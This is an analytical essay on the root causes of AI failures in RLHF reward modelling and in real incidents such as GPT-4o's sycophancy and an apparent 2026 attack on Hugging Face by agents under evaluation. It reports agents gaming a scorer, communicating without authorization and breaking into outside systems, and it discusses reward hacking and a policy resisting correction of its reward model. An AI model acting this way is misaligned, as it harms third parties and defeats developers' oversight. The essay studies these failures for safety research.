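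With a Llama policy of 8 billion parameters, the team measured how often its answers beat a baseline model's, adjusting for length:

| Reward model | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen after extra training on labelled comparisons | 30.5% |
| R2M without retraining | 24.4% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M without the highest-against-lowest comparisons | 31.5% |
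| R2M without the term that widens differences | 32.3% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The policy does better with R2M than with a frozen reward model, but only when the hidden states are real. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The number of human labels stayed the same, so these results suggest that some faulty learning can be corrected without collecting more labels.

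But R2M can't learn from its own rankings that an answer it ranks first is bad. If it scored C at 1.6 in the example with three outputs, C would become the preferred answer, and training would make R2M prefer it even more strongly. The hidden states might contain signs that C is a poor answer, but training on these comparisons would teach the model to ignore them. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the evaluator could mark down an exploit.

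The cause of the gain is also unclear, because R2M changes the inputs, the training method and the spread of the scores at the same time. Without the highest-against-lowest comparisons, the only training left was the term that widens the differences between scores, yet about half of the gain over the frozen model remained. Larger differences can strengthen optimization without making the reward model more accurate.

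Huang, Xia and colleagues say that R2M allows larger policy updates without overoptimization. Their main evidence is the higher win rate at the end of training, together with a larger KL divergence. A final win rate can't show whether quality peaked earlier and then fell. They plotted the reward during training, but those scores came from R2M itself.

### An experiment that would cross the causes

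The experiments so far mostly change one cause at a single setting of the others, which isn't enough when causes interact. A factorial experiment tests every combination. For reward-model overoptimization, it could use these factors:

| Factor | Settings |
| --- | --- |
| Number of labels | 1,000 or 4,000 comparisons |
| Source of the labelled outputs | Reference policy, or a policy already optimized against an earlier reward model |
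| Quality of the labels | Quick human judgement, careful human judgement, or the known right answer |
| Strength of optimization | Several distances from the reference policy |

The first three factors give 12 kinds of reward model, and training each kind with eight random seeds would give 96 models. Varying the strength of optimization would require no more reward models, because the team can measure the true reward at several points during each run. The task would need to have correct answers that don't depend on the evaluators, as Wen and colleagues' reading questions do.

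The outputs that people label have to come from the same optimized policy in every condition. In ordinary iterated RLHF, changing the quality of the labels would also change the policy, and therefore the outputs that people label next. Preparing a pool of outputs in advance prevents this. The team would then train a new policy from scratch against each finished reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did with their frozen reward models.

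If harm remained with many careful labels from both sources but disappeared with the known right answers, the evaluators' approval would be the wrong objective. If harm occurred even with the known right answers but disappeared when the team added labels or changed their source, the learning would be at fault. The table has no factor for the cost of evaluation, because cost affects the results through the labels developers can afford. If a careful judgement takes four times as long as a quick one, 1,000 careful labels cost as much as 4,000 quick ones, and comparing those two conditions shows which is the better use of the same budget. Comparing 1,000 with 4,000 careful labels shows what developers would gain if the price fell by three quarters.

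The design would also measure interactions. If *V* is the true reward with a given number of labels and a given strength of optimization, the interaction between quality and source is

$$\big[V(\text{careful, optimized}) - V(\text{quick, optimized})\big] - \big[V(\text{careful, reference}) - V(\text{quick, reference})\big]$$

A value of zero would mean that careful judgement helps equally whichever outputs people judge. A positive value seems more likely, because optimized policies produce a larger number of persuasive wrong answers for careful evaluators to reject.

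None of the five studies reported in this section crossed all four factors. Wolf and colleagues varied the number of labels and their source, but all their labels came from the gold model. Ibarz and colleagues came closer. They varied the number of labels, compared human labels with a program's at two of those numbers, added random errors, and froze the reward model. But they added the errors only with the full number of labels, and they froze only reward models trained on the program's labels, so their results can't show whether freezing does more harm when the reward model has learned from people who reward the wrong thing.

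## Other accidents with more than one root

Other machine-learning accidents also fit more than one description in the 2016 taxonomy. We can compare them by applying three tests to each. If the failure would occur even with perfect learning, that suggests a wrong objective. If unlimited evaluation would prevent it, that suggests the objective was too hard to evaluate often enough. If matching the conditions of use to those of training would prevent it, that suggests distribution shift.

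### Two cases that sort cleanly

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to maximize these points. The policy found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

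This failure would survive perfect learning, because circling earns more points than completing the course in the normal way. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a "shaping reward", an extra reward given on the way to a goal to make learning easier, and notes that it changed the optimal policy. Shaping rewards don't have this effect if they are potential-based. In the simplest version, moving from state *s* to state *s*′ earns

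$$F(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ could be the distance covered along the course. A boat that returns to where it started then loses as much as it gained, so circling earns nothing. Matching the conditions wouldn't have helped either, because the policy trained and raced in the same game.

The answer is less clear for free evaluation. OpenAI says that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, so free evaluation might have prevented the failure. But anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see the problem. The developers used the score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of the race, not because watching was too expensive. If free evaluation would prevent a failure, that points to cost as a cause only if cost was what stopped developers from evaluating properly.

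Suppose a team trains a model to detect pedestrians in photographs, and every pedestrian in the training photographs is on a marked crossing. The model then misses someone who crosses elsewhere. Faulty learning is the only cause of this failure. The objective was right, and labelling a photograph takes only seconds, so making it even quicker to label the same photographs would not help. The failure would not occur if everyone used marked crossings, or if the training photographs also showed people crossing elsewhere.

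### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of feedback and of the model's memory of past conversations. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably favoured agreeable answers.

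OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. A made-up example shows how combining them can go wrong. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.2 points, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

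The thumbs-up signal fits the description of a wrong objective, because even with unlimited clicks and a perfect learner, the same mixture of rewards would still favour flattery wherever users reward it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the company trained on something other than the objective it had written down. This is a clearer case of a wrong objective than a reward model's mistaken score for a strange output, because OpenAI chose which signals to use and how to weight them, while nobody chose the mistaken score.

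Slow, expensive evaluation also fits as a cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users can give feedback with a click, but it takes months to find out whether months of encouragement did them good. OpenAI could have used that judgement as the reward if it had been available immediately and for free.

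There is little evidence of faulty learning. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and these users seemed to like it. If the reward had been wrong only because it misjudged unfamiliar answers, users who saw those answers should have disliked them. Their approval was real, like that of the misled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. OpenAI also hasn't published how the quality of the answers changed during training, so we can't tell whether they improved first and then got worse, as they do in overoptimization.

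The evaluations failed to stop the release of the sycophantic model, though they didn't cause its sycophancy. The A/B tests looked good, but they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so they partly measured the same signal that training had already rewarded. The offline evaluations, which run on fixed datasets, also looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Both kinds of test were substitutes for a fuller evaluation of the model, so the closest root cause is that such an evaluation takes a lot of resources.

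Cost doesn't explain everything that went wrong with the testing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their doubts against the good test results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong. It already had at least some of the better evidence but gave it too little weight, a mistake that none of the three roots covers.

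Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Because the rollback undid every change at once, it can show that the update was responsible but not which part of it was. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

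### Deployed systems and the people around them

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the 2016 paper's problems with real cases. The examples for safe exploration, a problem of faulty learning, are two fatal crashes. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

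Both cars failed at something like the task of the made-up pedestrian detector. Perfect learning would have prevented both crashes, but Raji and Dobbe think that is the wrong thing to focus on. The companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so they had to expect such errors and relied on a person in the car to catch them. The US National Transportation Safety Board therefore looked closely at why that safeguard failed.

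The Uber operator had been looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior and warn them but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as a cause. The Tesla driver could have braked at any time, but had come to rely on Autopilot and didn't understand its limits. The Board found that Tesla's method of checking whether drivers were paying attention was ineffective.

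Uber's managers could already see what the operators did, but they didn't check enough. Even a perfect evaluation of every trip wouldn't have helped unless someone acted on it. This is why Raji and Dobbe conclude that technical categories leave out causes in organizations and in how people use a system.

They play down the technical failures too much when they call the lack of engagement with safety features the primary cause of both crashes. The Uber car would have done no harm if it had recognized the pedestrian, and might have done none if the operator had been watching. In Rothman's terms, the two failures are slices of the same pie, so neither is primary. Investigators may have good reason to emphasize the operator when choosing a remedy, since a company can supervise its staff today but can't perfect its software that quickly. This doesn't make the software failure any less a cause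 of the crash.

Their third case is less relevant. Netflix exposed private viewing records through a competition to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued. The harm came from how the company used data to build the system, not from what the system recommended. Amodei and colleagues had set privacy aside as a separate problem, so the case shows a limit they had already stated.

The fourth case fits the taxonomy better than Raji and Dobbe suggest. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson relied on official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 a new drug led doctors to revise the guidelines for lung cancer, on evidence from 55 patients. Only four of them had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's predictions.

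All three roots arguably contributed here. Following the old guidelines was the wrong objective once the evidence changed, because even a system that had learned them perfectly would have recommended outdated treatment. If the developers could have learned every patient's outcome immediately and for free, they wouldn't have needed the guidelines as a stand-in. And if the evidence hadn't changed, the guidelines would have remained a good guide. However, a bigger budget alone wouldn't have made better evaluation possible, because the obstacle was partly legal.

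This example has a weakness too, because Raji and Dobbe attribute the end of the Houston project to these problems, including Watson's failure to adapt to the 2018 drug, but the article they cite for the project's end dates from 2017. They also report that no doctor was confident enough to use the tool on actual patients, so the harm was a wasted investment and a risk to patients that never materialized.

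Four cases picked to match the 2016 problems can show that organizational causes exist, but not how common they are. Raji and Dobbe's statement that investigators "hardly ever" blame a technical malfunction therefore needs much broader evidence. Macrae writes in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that there has been little systematic study of these sources of failure.

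### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break into test software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack, so it counts as an accident even though it was a security breach.

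OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names causes in training, the evaluation and the company's response. METR examined the agents' behaviour and the benchmark's contribution, but not training, safeguards or OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of the causes below.

| Contributing cause | Nearest root |
| --- | --- |
| Training had rewarded some cheating | Wrong objective, costly evaluation |
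| Many tasks were impossible or close to it, and the agents rarely gave up | Wrong objective |
| Agents carried habits of cooperation from multi-agent training into tasks meant for one agent | Faulty learning |
| Agents were mistaken about how the benchmark scored them | Faulty learning |
| OpenAI hadn't applied its usual safeguards and monitoring to these evaluations | None |
| Staff didn't respond adequately to early warnings | None |

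Perfect learning could have prevented much of the attack, but none of the cheating. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. A perfect learner would also cheat wherever cheating increased its reward. But most of the agents had already obtained the data they needed for a passing score by cheating. They carried on because they expected the scorer to check their method too. It didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Agents with perfect beliefs about the scorer could have submitted their answers and stopped.

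That conclusion assumes that the agents attacked Hugging Face for the sake of their scores. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares the published accounts, which disagree about the details. Hugging Face's analysts thought the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, whereas METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The tasks also pushed the agents towards cheating. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. That estimate can exceed 22% because a model may solve a task in an unintended way. If a task is impossible and the scorer gives no credit for reporting that, an agent can score only by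 cheating. OpenAI is now changing the objective by adding rewards for stopping safely or asking for clarification.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) supports this part of the explanation. In its simulation of the incident, agents that couldn't finish a task asked for help through a channel that nobody had assigned to them. The replication covers only this first step. The paper also sorts incidents by root cause and counts any incident with two root causes under both.

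If evaluation took no time or money, training would probably have rewarded less of the cheating. Checking an agent's result is much easier than checking everything it did to get there, and coding models learn to game the automatic tests that check their results. Even after the incident, METR's investigators couldn't read the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found unreliable. But cost is a poor explanation for the missing monitoring, because OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning and ran them on many training runs. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

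OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from training in which agents were allowed to work together. That resembles goal misgeneralization, because a habit that was correct in one setting continued in another. But in rare cases, agents without permission to communicate had already found ways to do so during training, and the behaviour became more common over one training run, so evaluating the model under its training conditions wouldn't have removed the habit.

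One of OpenAI's follow-up tests comes close to isolating a single cause. The company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and changed the prompt and software together, but an effect of that size is hard to dismiss. The result doesn't rule out training as a cause, because the model must already have had the tendency that the prompt and software suppressed.

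No comparable test has isolated the causes in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it also wants them to be able to remove parts of the data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. One training run without the multi-agent tasks, another without the tasks that rewarded cheating, and a third without either would show what each contributed and whether they interact.

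### Causes outside the three roots

OpenAI says the changes in its GPT-4o update looked tolerable alone but became harmful in combination. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) similarly argues that some of the individual misbehaviours in the Hugging Face attack weren't egregious, but that they compounded over many thousands of runs. Tests that look for one fault in one run will tend to miss such combinations.

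In the mixed cases other than Watson, people also had a protection available and didn't use it well. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, Uber's managers could review their operators, and Tesla's driver could brake. Before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May. A monitoring tool flagged further activity on 27 June, but the run continued, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which cites the company's technical report. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the shuttle Challenger, where people knew the hazards beforehand but, for social, political and economic reasons, didn't act on them.

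Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The testers found GPT-4o slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly flagged it as sycophantic, and the OpenAI managers who dealt with the outage in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Still, these failures can't be attributed to a wrong objective, evaluation that takes too much time or money, or faulty learning. We could add a fourth question to the original three, which is whether the failure would still have happened if people had acted properly on what they already knew. The GPT-4o failure and the Uber crash probably would not have.

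A defender of the 2016 taxonomy can reply that it classifies why a system behaves badly, not why nobody stopped it. GPT-4o would have been just as sycophantic if OpenAI had never released it, and the Uber car would have failed to identify the pedestrian even with an attentive operator. The reply is fair in those cases, although Amodei and colleagues define an accident by the harm that a "designed and deployed" system produces, and deployment involves more than training. It works less well for the Hugging Face incident. Some of the safeguards that OpenAI left out would only have blocked or reported what the agents did, but the ChatGPT system prompt and software apparently change how often the model attempts an attack, so the organizational decision to leave them out also helped to cause the behaviour.

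## Arguments for treating the roots as one problem and for keeping them apart

Researchers disagree about what kind of failure reward-model overoptimization is. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents that "exploit gaps in misspecified reward functions", which suggests that the objective is wrong. Liu and colleagues call reward hacking "a problem of decision-making under model misspecification" and, in the same section, also describe it as distribution shift. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) "reframe this problem as the shortcut learning problem". A shortcut here is a feature, such as length, that correlates with people's choices in the training data but isn't what they wanted. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) blame "spurious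 features that are not causally related to human labels".

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "misspecified." In the 2022 paper, it means that somebody chose the wrong objective, because the experimenters built four environments with flawed reward functions. In statistics, a model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters would make it correct, which the 2016 taxonomy counts as faulty learning. Liu and colleagues use the word more loosely for any error in the reward model, including errors from too few labels. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it for the mistake of trying to use a single reward function to represent people who disagree with one another.

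### Different descriptions, different remedies

The rest of the disagreement matters more, because developers who accept different descriptions will try different repairs. In Ye and colleagues' method, developers list the suspected shortcuts, and training penalizes any correlation between the reward model's score and those features. Yang and colleagues want to avoid the list, since developers can't foresee every exploit. Their reward model splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one. Training also pushes the reward model to prevent a second predictor from inferring people's preferences from the other part.

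Both methods suit a case in which people chose long answers because those answers were informative and the reward model learned to reward length. But if people choose an answer because it flatters them, flattery is a cause of the labels, and a reward model that depended only on the causes of the labels would still reward it. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o may have reflected this kind of preference. Developers could still put flattery on Ye and colleagues' list, but they would be overruling the evaluators rather than correcting what the reward model learned from them.

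It is also hard to see how Yang and colleagues' method could identify causes. Every term in its training objective comes from the same comparisons, and a feature that merely predicts people's choices looks the same in those data as one that causes them. They do report less sensitivity to length and flattery, but this may be because the method also penalizes excess information in the part that determines the score.

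Penalizing correlation has a different problem. Suppose that quality *q* and length *l*, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.5 because good answers tend to be longer. Subtracting *b* times the length from the quality leaves a score whose covariance with length is 0.5 − *b*, so removing the correlation completely gives

$$r = q - 0.5\,l$$

A length penalty can make a reward model prefer the shorter of two equally good answers. Ye and colleagues use a penalty of adjustable strength, so their reward models need not have this preference. But such a penalty could explain the preference for short answers that Lamparth and colleagues found after a correction for length.

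### The argument for a single problem

The best argument for treating the roots as one problem assumes away most of the usual faults and still arrives at a failure:

1. People's judgement of any outcome is exactly what the designers want, but it is too expensive to use as the reward throughout training.
2. The designers therefore train a reward model on these judgements and keep retraining it as the policy trains. The reward model is still wrong about some unfamiliar outcomes.
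3. The policy pursues a high score from the reward model and hasn't learned some other goal.
4. The policy can plan, so it can find a way to reach a high-scoring outcome that it has never tried.
5. The highest-scoring outcomes include unfamiliar ones that are very bad.

Under these premises, the policy may well aim for a bad outcome even though the human judgement is perfect and the policy has learned what its training rewarded. This happens because of how the two training processes interact. Reward learning removes errors where there are data, and policy training moves the policy to wherever errors remain. Costly evaluation, faulty learning and a wrong objective would then be three descriptions of the same conflict.

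The fifth premise depends on how the reward model generalizes. Suppose that the best familiar outcome scores 3, and that the scores of unfamiliar outcomes are drawn at random from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A search through 1,000 unfamiliar outcomes will find one above 3 about 74% of the time, and a search through 10,000 will almost always find one. If the average were −5, even a search through a billion would almost certainly fail. Real scores aren't random, but the declines that Gao and colleagues measured show that reward models can overrate enough unusual outputs to cause harm.

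The two processes only partly work against each other. Policy training exploits an error until somebody labels it, but it also makes the error much easier to find, as in the example with three outputs. The conflict therefore does lasting damage only if the labels arrive too late.

### Whether retraining comes too late

When a policy learns by trial and error, labelers can usually catch an exploit before training makes it common. The algorithms used in RLHF reinforce outputs that the policy has already produced, so an exploit has to appear in the samples first. The people who label those samples then have a chance to mark it down, as the evaluator did in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments.

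A policy that plans may carry out its first exploit at full scale. If the result is irreversible, correcting the reward model afterwards won't help. The policy might also foresee the correction and try to prevent it, because the correction would lead to outcomes that the current reward model scores lower. The catastrophic version of the argument therefore depends on the fourth premise.

One objection is that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't produce systems that search for whatever would get the highest possible score. When language models game their tests, they typically write code that passes without solving the task. Training may have reinforced unintended solutions of this sort, and a model can produce them without such a search.

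Other evidence supports the opposite side. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, recent models often reason about how developers evaluate them and "purposefully take misaligned actions to get high reward". In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. These systems were planning around tests and scorers rather than a learned reward model, and their training had already rewarded some cheating. Still, these cases make the third and fourth premises much less hypothetical.

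If the roots were one problem, we would expect repairs to the reward model alone, or to the policy alone, to achieve little. The experiments only partly support this. Retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs removed the collapse that Wolf and colleagues saw in the first round. But Gao and colleagues reduced overoptimization by using a larger reward model, without changing how the two processes interact.

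Fixing only one cause can also create a new fault. For example, developers could penalize any outcome unlike those in the reward model's data, which should keep the policy from reaching most of the outcomes that the model overrates. But developers don't object to novelty itself, and a capable system trained with this penalty would have a reason to keep the world from changing. The penalty could therefore make the objective wrong.

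The argument also proves less than it seems to, because its first premise assumes that human judgement is perfect. It can show that costly evaluation and faulty learning combine into one failure, and that the policy then has a harmful objective, but not that mistaken human judgement belongs to the same problem. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved many wrong outputs before any reinforcement learning took place, so a conflict between policy training and reward learning can't explain those mistakes.

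### What remains when no single decision matters much

Christiano, whose 2017 experiments compared early labels with continuing ones, has proposed a way to separate the quality of evaluation from distribution shift. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

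To make this precise, let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected total value if the system gives output *y* at step *t* and behaves as the designers want from then on. Let *y*ₜ be what the system actually does and *y*\*ₜ what a well-aligned system would do. Doing the right thing at step *t* + 1 has the same expected value as being aligned from that step on, so *U*ₜ₊₁(*y*\*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ). The intermediate terms of the following sum therefore cancel:

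$$U_0(y^*_0) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

The left side is the total loss compared with a system that was aligned throughout, and the right side adds up the losses from single decisions. Training that steadily reduces the loss on each new decision therefore also controls the total. Under suitable conditions, known results about learning from a stream of data limit the total loss to something proportional to

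$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the number of steps before new data affect the system's decisions, and *T* is the number of decisions.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions worth 1 each, no decision can lose more than 1, and retraining takes 100 steps. If we ignore the constant of proportionality, the limit is 100,000, or 10% of the total value. Over 100 million decisions, the limit falls to 1% of the total value. But if a single decision among the first million could destroy all the value, ρ would be a million and the limit would be 100 billion, which is far more than the total value and so guarantees nothing.

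Both sides of the dispute about retraining can agree that it works when ρ*k* is small, and that it can fail when one action can do enormous damage or disable the retraining. Ordinary RLHF for summarization is close to the low-stakes case, since a bad summary wastes a few minutes of its reader's time, but an agent that can break into another company's servers is not.

The proof covers only convex losses, where gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks, provided that training can find the aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. The result also assumes that the system can't corrupt its own training and that *U*ₜ is known, although the right decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years.

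Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a lot of harm if people misjudge them. Each flattering answer from GPT-4o was low-stakes, but retraining on more thumbs-up ratings would have produced more flattery. Giving people more time doesn't always help them judge better. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries had unlimited time and still missed over half of the critical errors.

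So continual retraining separates faults that new labels can repair from faults in the labels themselves. It doesn't separate a wrong objective from costly evaluation, because both leave the developers without a good enough *U*ₜ. Christiano also doubts that the problems can be divided more cleanly. He thinks a core difficulty is how models generalize from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't, and that this can't be separated from the problem of finding a good objective.

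The cost of evaluation also affects how much harm a shift can do. If developers can afford new labels only once a month instead of once a day, *k* and the limit on the loss both become about 30 times as large.

Casper and colleagues point out another way retraining can fail. Features that the reward model overrates gradually become more common in the feedback data, and those it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing varied alternatives, people have nothing better to choose, and the error becomes hard to correct. Christiano's formal definition assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, which would keep some alternatives in the data. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in policies that continued from one round to the next.

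### The practical case for separate roots

The main reason to keep the roots apart is that the wrong remedy can waste a great deal of money. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which more data would never help. Evaluators always recognize that actions of type A are worth 1. They recognize that actions of type B are worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook the value and rate them 0. If they compare the two, they prefer A 60% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula would learn

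$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

and the policy would choose A, although B has an average rating of 4. A larger reward model or fresh comparisons wouldn't change this. Asking for numerical ratings would fix the ranking, and so would helping people to notice what they overlook. Developers who thought of every failure of RLHF as a conflict between two training processes would look in the wrong place.

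Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into groups according to the part of the process that fails. They define the reward-model and policy groups by assuming that the previous part worked:

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | People's evaluations are poor | People approve of an answer because it sounds confident |
| Reward model | The reward model is poor even though the feedback is good | The reward model relies on an accidental feature of the data |
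| Policy | The policy is poor even though the reward reflects people's evaluations | The policy learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training |
| Joint training | Each learner changes what the other learns from | The policy moves to outputs where the reward model is inaccurate |

This grouping doesn't match the 2016 roots one to one. The human-feedback group includes both the cost of good evaluation and evaluators who approve of the wrong things, while faulty learning is spread across the other three groups. Amodei and colleagues had already said that costly evaluation makes reward hacking worse, and the joint-training group likewise implies that the parts interact.

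Overoptimization appears in two of the groups. Casper and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' experiments as evidence that optimizing any imperfect reward model leads to reward hacking, and again when discussing how a policy moves to where the reward model is inaccurate. They class the first problem as "fundamental", meaning that a full solution would require something other than RLHF, and the second as "tractable", meaning that better RLHF could deal with it. The two classifications are compatible if "tractable" applies to particular errors in a reward model, which new labels can repair, and "fundamental" to the fact that some error will always remain. A developer who looked up overoptimization in only one of the groups would still misjudge how much retraining can achieve.

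If the roots were fully separate, each repair would remove its own fault even if the others remained. Some repairs do seem to work this way, such as the visual cues that OpenAI added for the robot hand's evaluators. But when evaluators and the reward model both overrate the same output, correcting only one of them may achieve nothing. The groups therefore help identify which repairs could help with a given fault, but they are a poor guide to how much one repair will improve the system.

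### Organizing plans instead of sorting failures

A third position is that we shouldn't assign whole failures to roots. Many failures have no single root cause, and even complete knowledge of what happened may not settle how to classify them.

Suppose programmers review a coding assistant's changes, and during training they approve every useful change and reject the rest. After release, the assistant starts to submit changes with hidden faults, and the programmers approve these changes too. If the objective was to make useful changes, it was correct and the assistant generalized badly, but if it was to make changes that programmers approve, it was wrong from the start. The training data fit both objectives because the approved changes were exactly the useful ones.

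To choose between the descriptions, we would have to say how the programmers would have rewarded a change with a well-hidden fault during training. But no such change came up, so the reward it would have received did not affect what the assistant learned.

We could avoid this by looking only at the feedback people actually gave. If some of it was bad, the developers should improve it. If all of it was good, they should train on more varied situations. This usefully connects each diagnosis to a remedy, but RLHF has two learners that get different feedback, so the diagnosis again depends on which one we consider.

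Alignment researchers often call a failure outer misalignment if the training objective is wrong, and inner misalignment if the trained system doesn't pursue that objective. Overoptimization can be both an outer failure for the policy and an inner failure for the reward model.

Real feedback is also rarely all good or all bad. Labellers often disagree, so at least some of their choices are probably mistaken, and there is no natural threshold for how many mistakes make the feedback the cause. Asking which cause was the main one doesn't help when the harm required several of them.

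The distinctions are more useful for organizing a plan. Developers can first decide what counts as good feedback, including whether a good output deserves a reward if the system produced it for a bad reason. They can then build a process that provides that feedback, and look for situations in which the trained system would still behave badly. They might find the same fault at more than one step, but they can repair it without first deciding which step it belongs to.

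Someone who prefers to sort failures can reply that investigators have to choose what to fix after an accident. Sorting sometimes works well, as it did for CoastRunners. A plan is also harder to prove wrong than a diagnosis. The single-problem view and the separate-roots view both imply specific things about which repairs will fail, whereas a developer who follows a plan can always say afterwards that a step needed more work.

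But developers can use the distinctions to make testable predictions about individual outputs. Suppose that they take some of the policy's highest-scoring outputs and have people judge each one twice, first quickly and then carefully:

| Quick judgement | Careful judgement | Repair to try first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Bad | Add quick labels on the policy's current outputs |
| Good | Bad | Pay for careful labels |
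| Good | Good, but the output later proves harmful | Change what evaluators see or what they are asked to judge |

Each row lists the repair expected to lower the scores of similar outputs after retraining, and the developers can check whether it does. A single policy may produce outputs of all three kinds, and the developers would then need all three repairs.
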